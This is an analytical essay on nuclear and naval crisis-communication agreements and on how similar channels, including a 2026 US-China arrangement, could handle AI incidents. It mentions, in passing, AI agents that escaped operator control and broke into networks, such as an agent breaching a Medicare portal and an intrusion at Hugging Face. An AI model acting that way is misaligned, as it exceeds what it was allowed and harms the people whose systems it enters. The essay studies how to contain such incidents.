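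The agreement provides for no inspections or penalties. Each government decides for itself whether an incident could create a risk of war, so one that wants to hide an accident can usually find an excuse not to report it. The duty to notify is most useful to a government that is innocent and wants the other side to know it.

### Third-party provocation in the negotiations

The Soviet negotiators wanted more than accident notices. Gerard Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, told President Nixon that the American side would soon present its views on accidents, unauthorised launches and "provocative attack". According to a telegram summarised alongside the letter, his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had asked on 30 April 1970 for measures against a war started "through provocative attack by a third party", which is catalytic war in Kahn's sense. Semenov's only example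 was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, presumably because it would be hard to tell who had launched a missile from an unseen submarine near the coast.

Semenov later passed Smith a note at a concert. On 9 July, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that committed provocative acts, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Histories of the talks describe a Soviet idea that the two powers would act jointly against such a country. China was the obvious candidate, since it had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on their common border in 1969. The U.S. Department of State's index to the records of the talks lists several papers on provocative attacks under the heading "China".

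Dobrynin replied that he too had had doubts about the wording, and that Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans objected. But he also said that Moscow's main political point was an agreement on provocative attack. Kissinger expected little trouble over the technical means of notification but worried about the political meaning of acting together, and the final agreement left that part out.

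No article of the 1971 agreement names third parties. A bomb set off by an outsider would still count as an "unexplained incident", so the two governments would have to tell each other what they knew, but the agreement doesn't commit them to punishing the culprit. Washington was just as wary a year later, during discussions of a broader agreement on preventing nuclear war. The U.S. Department of State's *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972) sets out the American president's position, despite its title, and warns against any wording that implied joint rule by the two powers.

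Joint action would be easier to accept if the provocateur were an AI agent that nobody controlled. In 1970 the United States would have had to side with the Soviet Union against China, whereas RAND's players wanted to work with China against the agents.

### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

Immediate notification requires a link that works at any hour. Under the *Hot Line Agreement* (1963), the two governments connected their capitals by transatlantic cable, with radio telegraph as a second route. Both carried written messages, which give leaders time to translate and think, whereas on the telephone they might misunderstand each other or reply too quickly. The cable proved fragile, and a Finnish farmer once cut it with his plough. In 1971 the governments agreed to add two satellite circuits and more terminals in each country.

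Most notices now go through two newer centres. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) created one in each capital to exchange notices about weapons and missile launches. In the United Nations copy, article 1 places each centre under its own government's control, and the preamble reaffirms the 1971 agreement and a 1972 agreement on naval incidents. The centres opened in 1988. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, they exchanged about 25,000 notices. Hardly any concerned an emergency, but exchanging them regularly keeps the equipment working and gives the staff practice.

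In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the system to computer security. Technical teams would exchange data about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country, the two governments would use the risk reduction centres to ask each other about serious cyber incidents, and a new telephone line would connect two senior officials.

| Link | Who staffs it | Form of message |
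|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Military crews with translators at the Pentagon, and a Russian team in Moscow | Written text, with test messages around the clock |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | State Department watch officers in Washington, and the Defence Ministry in Moscow | Written notices, mostly on standard forms |
| Cyber arrangement (2013) | Computer emergency teams, the two centres, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Technical data, written questions, and secure telephone calls |

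The Obama administration made the best-known use of the cyber arrangement on 31 October 2016, when it warned Moscow through the risk reduction centres about Russian interference in the American election. Moscow received the message and gave a noncommittal answer. The interference was deliberate, so there was no mistake to correct.

### Evidence that warnings help, and that they fail

The hotline's clearest success came on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, after aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. For about an hour officials in Washington did not know who was responsible, and the Soviet Union was one possibility. The attacker was Israel, which said it had made a mistake. President Johnson then used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate.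 Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

Israel had already admitted responsibility, so the hotline wasn't needed to identify the attacker. It helped instead with the next danger, that Moscow or Cairo might mistake the American aircraft for the start of an attack. Nobody can show that they would have done so without the message, but sending it took little effort and removed the risk.

The Soviet Union's behaviour in 1986 suggests that governments can learn to report accidents. In April it said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor accident until two days later, after radiation had set off alarms in Sweden. In October, when an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic, the Soviet government told the US government within about a day and said there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion. But the submarine was close to the American coast, and the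 US Navy would have noticed it anyway.

The two governments have a worse record of notifying each other about false alarms. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Moscow apparently learned of this from the press, and Leonid Brezhnev sent President Carter a letter of complaint. The Soviet Union kept its own false alarm of 1983, which Petrov judged correctly, secret for years. Neither government much wanted to tell its enemy that its warning system had failed, although article 3 at least arguably covered such cases.

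A government can also receive a notice and fail to pass it to the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the people who received the message did not pass it to the Russian radar operators in time. The operators reported a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The people who received OpenAI's email to Services Australia also did not pass it on in time. In 2022 India had a military hotline to Pakistan and an agreement on nuclear accidents, yet Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline to report its stray missile.

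Even when a message reaches the right person, he may not believe it. In December 1979 Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter publicly called this untrue. Lies like this one make later honest messages harder to believe.

### The balloon and the refused call

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a secure line. Beijing refused the call. Five days later a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that the United States had acted irresponsibly by using force against the balloon, and so had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

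China thus treated the call as a favour that Washington had to earn. Americans tend to think of a crisis line as safety equipment that matters most when relations are bad. Some Chinese officials have reportedly compared such arrangements to seat belts for a speeding driver, because they make American patrols near China less risky and so encourage more of them. Other calls have also gone unanswered. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that calls on lines to Beijing had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

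The refusal probably did little harm, since the balloon was already in the sea and neither country was about to attack. Diplomats were also still talking, and Beijing had said through them that the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. American officials later accepted that the wind had probably carried it off its intended route, but they still said it was for spying. Beijing therefore seems to have told the truth about the route while lying about the purpose. A government whose hacking agent strayed beyond its target would be tempted to do the same, and lying about the agent's purpose would make it harder for others to believe that the agent had strayed.

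A month later, *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presented the balloon as a sign of how easily an accident could lead to miscalculation. It urged the two countries to develop shared confidence-building measures for military AI, which are limited steps, such as advance notice, that make a rival's actions easier to interpret.

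A written notice sent to an office staffed all night can deliver its facts even if the other government is too angry to reply. Austin's call, by contrast, required Wei to pick up the telephone, and Wei probably needed permission from the Communist Party's leaders to do so.

### Which links still work

The written links between Washington and Moscow have kept working when relations were very bad. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent the United States an automatic warning through the risk reduction centres 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed it had received notice. American satellites would have detected the launch but not what the missile carried, so the warning was useful even during a war.

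The hotline and the two centres still appear to be in service in 2026, but the centres have less to do because New START's requirements to exchange notices ended when the treaty expired in February. The 1971 agreement and the 1988 agreement on missile launches do not depend on New START. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) examines the wider consequences of the treaty's expiry.

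The cyber links are in worse condition. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 interrupted the regular talks that went with them, and in April 2022 a Russian security official said that Washington had closed its channel for discussing cybersecurity. The centres could still carry a question about an intrusion, but a useful answer is doubtful. Governments also cut links in protest. In April 2017 Russia suspended a line used to keep American and Russian aircraft apart over Syria, after American missiles hit a Syrian air base.

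American and Chinese commanders began talking again after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. Their telephone links still exist, but China has shown that it may refuse to use them when the United States most wants to talk.

Technology could weaken the links that remain. *Lost Signals* (Murphy, November 2026) examines whether leaders can still trust the old hotlines when they need them, and makes technical and political recommendations. RAND's players had a similar worry about their own messages.

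### Notices about AI incidents

Much of the 1971 agreement assumes that the government owns the dangerous object and will quickly notice when something happens to it. An AI agent often belongs to a company, which may not notice an incident. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. If a promise like article 2 had covered AI, the US government could have stayed silent for those 83 days without breaking it, because it could not report a breach it did not know about. Such a promise would achieve little without domestic laws that make companies look for these incidents and tell their own government within hours.

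The request for information in article 5 may therefore be more useful than the notice in article 2. The victim will sometimes find the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did, and need somebody to ask. The accused government should avoid a confident denial that it may have to withdraw. A standard form could help by separating "we have searched our companies' records and found nothing" from "we have not searched yet". The distinction matters because the first denial caused much of the harm in the imagined breach of a Chinese ministry.

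Nuclear accidents are also rare. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious ones between 1950 and 1980, about one a year. AI agents could cause far more incidents than that, most of them trivial, and a government that reported them all might bury the important one. The 1971 threshold, a risk of nuclear war, would exclude almost every AI incident. The sender would also have to guess how frightened the recipient is, which is hard because the same test file on a server may be a nuisance one month and alarming the next. A threshold based on the target would be easier to apply, for example any unauthorised entry into another state's military networks, power grid or hospitals. The risk reduction centres have shown that a small staff can handle thousands of notices on standard forms.

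An early notice can be good evidence of innocence, because a government whose spying has not been detected would rarely report it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government with a runaway agent reports it before the victim complains in half of all cases, and that a government running a spying operation does so in one case in 50. An early notice is then 25 times as likely to come from an innocent government as from a guilty one. If the victim initially put the chance of innocence at 50 per cent, the notice would raise it to 96 per cent. The same explanation given after an accusation is much weaker evidence. If innocent governments always say it was an accident and guilty ones say so half the time, the explanation would raise the chance from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent. An intelligence service might still report a harmless intrusion to distract from a serious one, so the victim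 would want evidence along with the notice.

The duty to disable the weapon applies only partly to AI agents. A developer can stop an agent that runs on its own servers and cancel the passwords it has stolen, but can do little about an agent that runs on an open-weight model on someone else's computer. A government that promised to stop every such agent would soon look either incompetent or dishonest.

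Article 3 of the 1971 agreement already covers some AI incidents. If an AI agent interfered with American or Russian missile warning systems in a way that could lead to nuclear war, the article would require notification even if no one knew who had sent the agent. China never joined the agreement, so a US-China channel for AI incidents would need its own notification requirement.

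## Proposed rules for incidents involving autonomous systems

Eight months after signing the nuclear agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed another on collisions and near misses between their warships, which were far more common than nuclear accidents. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a modern version of this second agreement for autonomous military systems.

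### The agreement between the navies

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, aircraft passed dangerously close, and crews on both sides made threatening movements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

The agreement begins with rules of conduct. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) compares them with those of later agreements. Ships must stay well clear of the other navy's ships and formations. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance from what they are watching. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side.

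Ships also use standard signals to show what they are about to do, and the two navies added a special set in the agreement's first year. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, they exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review what went wrong.

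The yearly review continued through some years of poor relations. The naval historian David Winkler describes the 1980 review in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). That April, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy counted eight incidents in about two weeks while its ship *Harlan County* was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The navy's chief considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May, but a legal adviser objected that the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans attended but declined the more extravagant entertainment.

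Both sides kept the reviews out of the press. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished. The admiral probably would not have said this in public.

The number and severity of incidents fell sharply after 1972, according to Air University, the US Air Force's college. Better relations in the 1970s could explain some of the drop. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, gave stronger evidence in 1983. He said that a pattern of harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at a review, and that the Americans changed the way their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

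Incidents continued after the agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) cites more than 300 incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships near Crimea, in waters where the rules were unclear because the agreement covered only the high seas.

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement also left out encounters between submarines, at American insistence, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Presumably the US Navy did not want to discuss where its submarines had been. Governments may well want the same exception for AI agents that break into foreign networks, because they want those agents to stay hidden too.

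### The version for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre worried about autonomous vessels that work as programmed as well as those that malfunction. A human captain understands an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous vessel follows its programming, which may lead it to do something its commander would never have chosen in that situation. The other navy cannot tell whether anyone chose the action. Horowitz and Scharre's proposed agreement therefore aims, in part, to clarify how much human intention lies behind a machine's behaviour.

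The proposed rules also draw on an older precedent, maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century. Under it, states agreed which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how he had to mark his own ship and how he had to treat a captured crew. Warships and licensed private raiders were out of contact with their governments, so captains had to be able to apply the rules without asking for instructions.

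The proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement" would have several parts:

- rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet foreign forces
- information about plans to deploy them in disputed areas
- consultations between militaries, possibly with a hotline for incidents as they happen

The agreement would not have to be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre suggested two further measures that could go with it: marking machines to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of some places.

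A foreign navy can watch what an autonomous vessel does, even though it can't read the vessel's code. If every navy announced that its autonomous ships would never fire first, everybody present could see when a ship broke that rule. The victim still wouldn't know whether the ship had malfunctioned or obeyed a secret order, but the navy that owned the ship would have a strong reason to explain quickly.

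Navies might also abandon the rules once doing so gave them an advantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow prize law, which exposed them to attack, so their crews stopped following it. Navies could likewise stop requiring autonomous weapons to wait until fired upon if waiting meant losing the battle.

### What became of the proposal

A fund run by the charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant in the workshop that followed thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined.

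CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the naval analyst Thomas Shugart, was more modest than the original proposal. He recommended that the United States first announce its own rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, then amend its existing maritime agreements with China, and only later negotiate anything broader. Either side could suspend almost all the rules at any time, and Shugart accepted that one or both might set them aside in a full crisis.

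He also noted that a rival can see a drone's position, movements, lights and, in some cases, weapons, but cannot readily tell whether the drone is autonomous or under remote control, which state owns it, or whether a government or a contractor is operating it. A victim trying to avoid misattribution most needs to know the facts that are hard to observe.

Shugart proposes giving autonomous machines a way to signal that their operators have lost control of them. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already do something similar at night by showing two red lights, one above the other. Such a warning would be more convincing evidence of an accident than an explanation given after a collision, though a navy planning an attack could also use the signal.

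In 2026 the agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems was still a proposal, although Horowitz had worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He recommended it again in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but wrote that the 1972 agreement had only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He thought a new agreement might build trust because it is so hard to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident. About 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but it sets out general principles and has no procedure for incidents. Talks on global rules had stalled by July, according to *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026).

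Even if governments adopted the agreement, it would miss many relevant incidents. It concerns military machines that other forces can see, so it would not cover the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, which was civilian software. It also would not cover bad advice from AI to a human crew. In spring 2026, American forces reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, and a source told CNN that this "almost started a war" (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*).

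Raynova describes two other agreements that come closer to what states need in a cyber incident. Under a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, a government that detects harmful interference with its command networks may tell the other side. If the other side finds that its own activities are responsible, it must quickly stop them. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, a state worried by unusual military activity can ask for an explanation and must get an answer within 48 hours. It can then ask for a meeting, to be held within another 48 hours.

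Both procedures let a government ask questions before making an accusation. The 48-hour limit suits a defence ministry asking its own army about its activities, but it would be much too short for asking every AI company in the country, as long as a company can take weeks to notice what its agents have done.

### Proposals for other links in the chain

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a disaster gets through only where the holes line up. The proposals below are also imperfect safeguards, all meant to contain an incident before the victim state strikes.

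| Proposal | Proposer | Status in late 2026 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory of national contacts for cyber incidents | UN expert groups, 2013 and 2015 | In use since 2024 | Nobody has to answer |
| Norm on weighing all the evidence | UN expert group, 2015 | Agreed, but voluntary | It sets no standard of proof |
| Independent attribution body | Microsoft and RAND, 2017 | Apparently not established | Governments would withhold their best evidence |
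| Identifiers and preserved logs for AI agents | Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Partial and mostly voluntary | Attackers would remove or steal the identifiers |
| Duty on companies to report incidents | Federation of American Scientists, among others | Some state and EU rules | Companies might avoid looking |

UN expert reports raised the idea of national contacts in 2013 and 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026). A later working group agreed in 2022 to create a UN directory of these contacts, and 92 states had named theirs when it opened (Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*). States can name both a diplomat and a technical expert. The directory could be the quickest way for two countries without diplomatic relations, such as Israel and Pakistan in the fake-threat episode of 2016, to find the right person.

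Governments listed in the directory are not obliged to reply to messages, and staff who rarely receive one may not be ready for an urgent one. The working group's final report in 2025 proposed standard templates for reporting incidents and asking for help, according to EU Cyber Direct's *A new era in cyber diplomacy*. In July 2026, at the first full session of the permanent UN body that took over the work, Russia pressed for improvements to the directory and for legally binding rules (NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026). The directory links only governments, so OpenAI could not have used it to warn Canberra.

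**The attribution norm.** The expert group of 2015 also agreed on 11 norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state that has suffered an incident should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the damage. The group also said in its report that an attack from a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Both points are sensible advice for a state harmed by a runaway agent. *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, published by interface, notes that the norms are voluntary and that states added guidance on them in 2021.

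The norm does not specify how sure a government should be before it acts, or how long it should wait. Considering context, which the norm mentions, could even mislead a government, as the confrontation with Iraq misled US officials in Solar Sunrise.

**An independent attribution body.** In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an organisation that would investigate cyberattacks and publish its evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. A RAND report that year, *Stateless Attribution*, proposed a consortium of technical experts and academics with no government members. An accused state might believe such a body more readily than its rival's intelligence agencies.

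The best evidence often comes from intelligence agencies, which won't share it with an international committee. An independent body might do better with AI incidents, because the decisive evidence could be a company's logs. METR and Redwood Research set a small precedent by studying the Hugging Face transcripts, but they published more than six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI chose to cooperate, and all three organisations are American.

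Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that AI agents carry an identifier that could show who developed the system, who runs it and whom to contact if something goes wrong. In 2025, OpenAI began signing the web requests of its public ChatGPT agent so that websites can check where the requests come from. If an agent acted outside its operator's control but kept its identifier, the victim could call the operator within minutes.

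An attacker would leave the identifier off, and an agent that breaks into another computer and works from there may lose it. A provocateur might steal one, just as hackers already steal API keys. Identifiers are therefore most useful for honest mistakes, and a victim should use one to try to contact the apparent operator, not treat it as proof of guilt.

Logs are harder to misuse if a company commits to them early. It could run each hour's log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and deposit the string with an outsider. Changing even one letter of the log would change the string. If an incident comes to light a month later, the company can hand over the log for the hour when it happened, and the victim can recompute the string and compare it with the deposited one. A match shows that nobody has edited the log since the deposit. The log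 may still have been incomplete at that point, so the victim also has to compare it with the traces on its own computers.

*Converging Risks* recommends that AI developers report incidents, with protection for commercial secrets, and that governments have channels for warning each other quickly. Some laws already require part of this. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

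These rules would have done little for Australia. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the theft of some medical statistics probably did not qualify. Any report would have gone to the Californian government or the EU, and neither would have had to pass it to the Australian government. Reporting deadlines also generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a company can avoid making reports by looking less hard for incidents. A reporting law would work better if it also required companies to search their logs regularly.

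### How much a denial proves

Much depends on what the accused government can say that a guilty one would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim is 70 per cent sure that a rival state attacked it. The rival denies it. A guilty state would send a denial with probability 0.8, because it sometimes prefers silence or wants the victim to know. An innocent state would do so with probability 0.9, since it may still be checking. The chance that the rival is guilty becomes

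$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.56}{0.83} \approx 0.67.$$

The denial has moved the victim only from 70 to 67 per cent, because guilty and innocent governments deny attacks almost equally often.

Now suppose that the rival instead reports the incident early and offers logs that the victim can check. A guilty state would do this with probability 0.05 and an innocent one with probability 0.5. Then

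$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.035}{0.185} \approx 0.19.$$

The difference could decide whether the victim strikes. If its leaders think waiting is as dangerous as a mistaken attack, the denial leaves them above their 50 per cent threshold for striking, while the notice takes them well below it.

The notice is less convincing if AI companies are slow to discover accidents. If innocent governments send an early notice in only one case in 20, they do so no more often than guilty ones, and the victim's suspicion stays at 70 per cent. Faster reporting by companies therefore makes their government's notice more credible.

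More reliable reporting by innocent states also makes silence more suspicious. With the original numbers, a guilty state fails to give early notice with probability 0.95 and an innocent one with probability 0.5, so silence raises the victim's certainty that the state is guilty from 70 to 82 per cent. If innocent states gave notice nine times out of ten, silence would raise it to 96 per cent. That would be dangerous for an innocent government that stayed silent only because its company had missed the incident.

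### What a notice costs

Although notices can be persuasive, governments may hesitate to send them, partly because they reveal capabilities. An escaped agent's logs show what it can do, which flaws it exploits and how closely its owner was watching. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious about agreements that might help China make its own military AI more reliable. Rivals might also provoke autonomous systems to see how they respond, then ask for an explanation.

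A government can limit how much it gives away by disclosing only the logs of the agent's actions on the victim's computers. The victim already has some record of those actions, so disclosing the logs reveals less, and the victim can check them against its own records to confirm that they are genuine. But an intelligence agency would want to keep the agent's reasoning secret, and that reasoning may be the best evidence that nobody ordered the attack.

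A company that reports an incident also admits fault. Other companies will have seen Australia consider criminal charges against OpenAI and may let their lawyers delay the next report. Lawmakers could make the penalty for a late report much heavier than the penalty for the accident. Reporting on time should not exempt a company from punishment for an incident such as breaking into a hospital.

The navies managed this problem by confessing in private. This would be harder with a commercial AI agent, because the victims might include thousands of patients or customers who have a right to know. A government could still send the facts privately first and agree on a date to publish them. That would give the other government a few days to check the evidence before politicians had to respond in public.

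The most serious drawback is that an attacker could use the notice as cover. A state might break into a power grid, report a runaway agent and supply convincing logs. In the example above, if guilty states did this one time in four instead of one in 20, a victim who received a notice would put the probability of guilt at 54 per cent instead of 19. A few exposed fakes could also lead states to distrust honest notices.

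A notice is harder for a guilty state to abuse if sending it means giving up access to the victim's systems. An attacker that asked the victim to cancel the stolen keys, as OpenAI asked Hugging Face to do, could no longer use them to get in. A useful notice should therefore list the stolen passwords, the flaws the agent exploited and any hidden accounts it created. An accidental intruder loses nothing by disclosing these, but a state that still means to attack would need another way in. It might already have one, so the victim would still have to search its own networks for anything the notice left out.

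## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It is the closest thing yet to an AI version of the 1971 nuclear agreement, but each government gave it only a sentence in its announcement. By early December neither seems to have said that the channel was working.

### From New York to Shenzhen

The idea became public on 20 September, after a weekend of talks in New York between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had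 not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the talks did not cover American export controls on chips.

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue about AI in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China confirmed both on 26 September, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November.

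A week later, Bessent was still describing the channel as something he would propose. He told Axios he thought Beijing would agree to a notification process (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He may have given the interview before the summit, or he may have meant only the detailed procedure. On 10 November, he said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

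Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the channel, but it is a short summary of a meeting that also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan, so the omission is only weak evidence that work on the channel has stalled.

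It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared since. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that the White House had meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, Xi's remarks in Shenzhen may have been part of the exchange, but the two presidents had a full agenda and are unlikely to have settled who answers the line at night. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

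### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of their agreement, which differ slightly in wording.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
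| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government did not use the term in its statement a day later. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

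Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal would not qualify, so an official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing report could argue that the incident did not involve super intelligence. The two governments could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that both terms cover any AI system.

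Their agendas overlap, but the American one is more detailed. Bessent expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in control. China's public summary listed only the risks and benefits of AI, though Xi's remarks in Shenzhen about human control are close to Bessent's second topic.

Beijing also worries that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against its government, a topic Washington may not want to discuss. China's spy chief warned of this in September, as Brown noted. If Beijing reported AI-written criticism of the Communist Party as an incident, Washington would probably see the report as a demand for censorship. A few such reports could lead staff in Washington to take the channel less seriously.

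### The military memorandum

At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's one-page statement had few details. Chinese state television said the militaries would sign "as soon as possible", according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026).

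Keeping the military line separate from the civilian one could be useful if Beijing again refused a call from the Pentagon, as it did over the balloon in 2023, because Chinese officials might still accept a message about a software accident from a civilian office. But neither government has said which line to use if an AI agent gets into a military network. The Pentagon and a civilian agency might send Beijing different accounts of the same incident, and Chinese analysts would wonder which was true.

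### What the two governments have not settled

Bessent's description of the incidents that would call for a message has varied. In September he described them as incidents that could affect national security, in the October interview as cases where something goes wrong with AI, and in November as serious incidents involving a country's own models. The Medicare breach would fit the October description but might not fit the other two.

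| Question | What officials have said publicly | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents must a government report? | Serious ones, without a definition | Officials may spend hours arguing about whether to send a message |
| Who staffs the line? | Nothing | A message may reach someone who doesn't know whom to tell |
| How fast is notice due? | Promptly, without a deadline | The victim may find the intrusion first |
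| What should the receiver do? | Nothing | The sender cannot interpret silence |
| Do incidents at private companies count? | Apparently, since companies make most of the models | A government can't report what a company has not told it |
| Do open-weight models count? | They came up in Bessent's account of the risks, but without a rule | The developer's government cannot see who is running them |

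Deciding who staffs the channel may be hard. Bessent and He are economic officials, and they discussed the channel during talks about tariffs. If their staff also run it, a trade dispute could interrupt it. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improvement in relations. The State Department office that exchanges nuclear notices with Moscow would be a safer choice to run the American end, because it is already staffed at all hours and does not deal with tariffs.

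It is also unclear what counts as a country's "own" model. Anthropic said the hackers in the GTG-1002 campaign worked for China, but they used an American model. Read literally, the rule would make the United States responsible for reporting that attack.

Open-weight models make this worse. In the October interview, Bessent said that some Chinese models were 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, had no guardrails, and could be used anywhere in the world. He thought Beijing had not realised how powerful they were until a Chinese model called Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent wants an agreement partly because of these models, so it would be strange to leave them out. But if a criminal in a third country downloads one and uses it to attack an American hospital, Beijing will know nothing about it, so a duty to help investigators recognise the model would be more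 realistic than a duty to report the attack.

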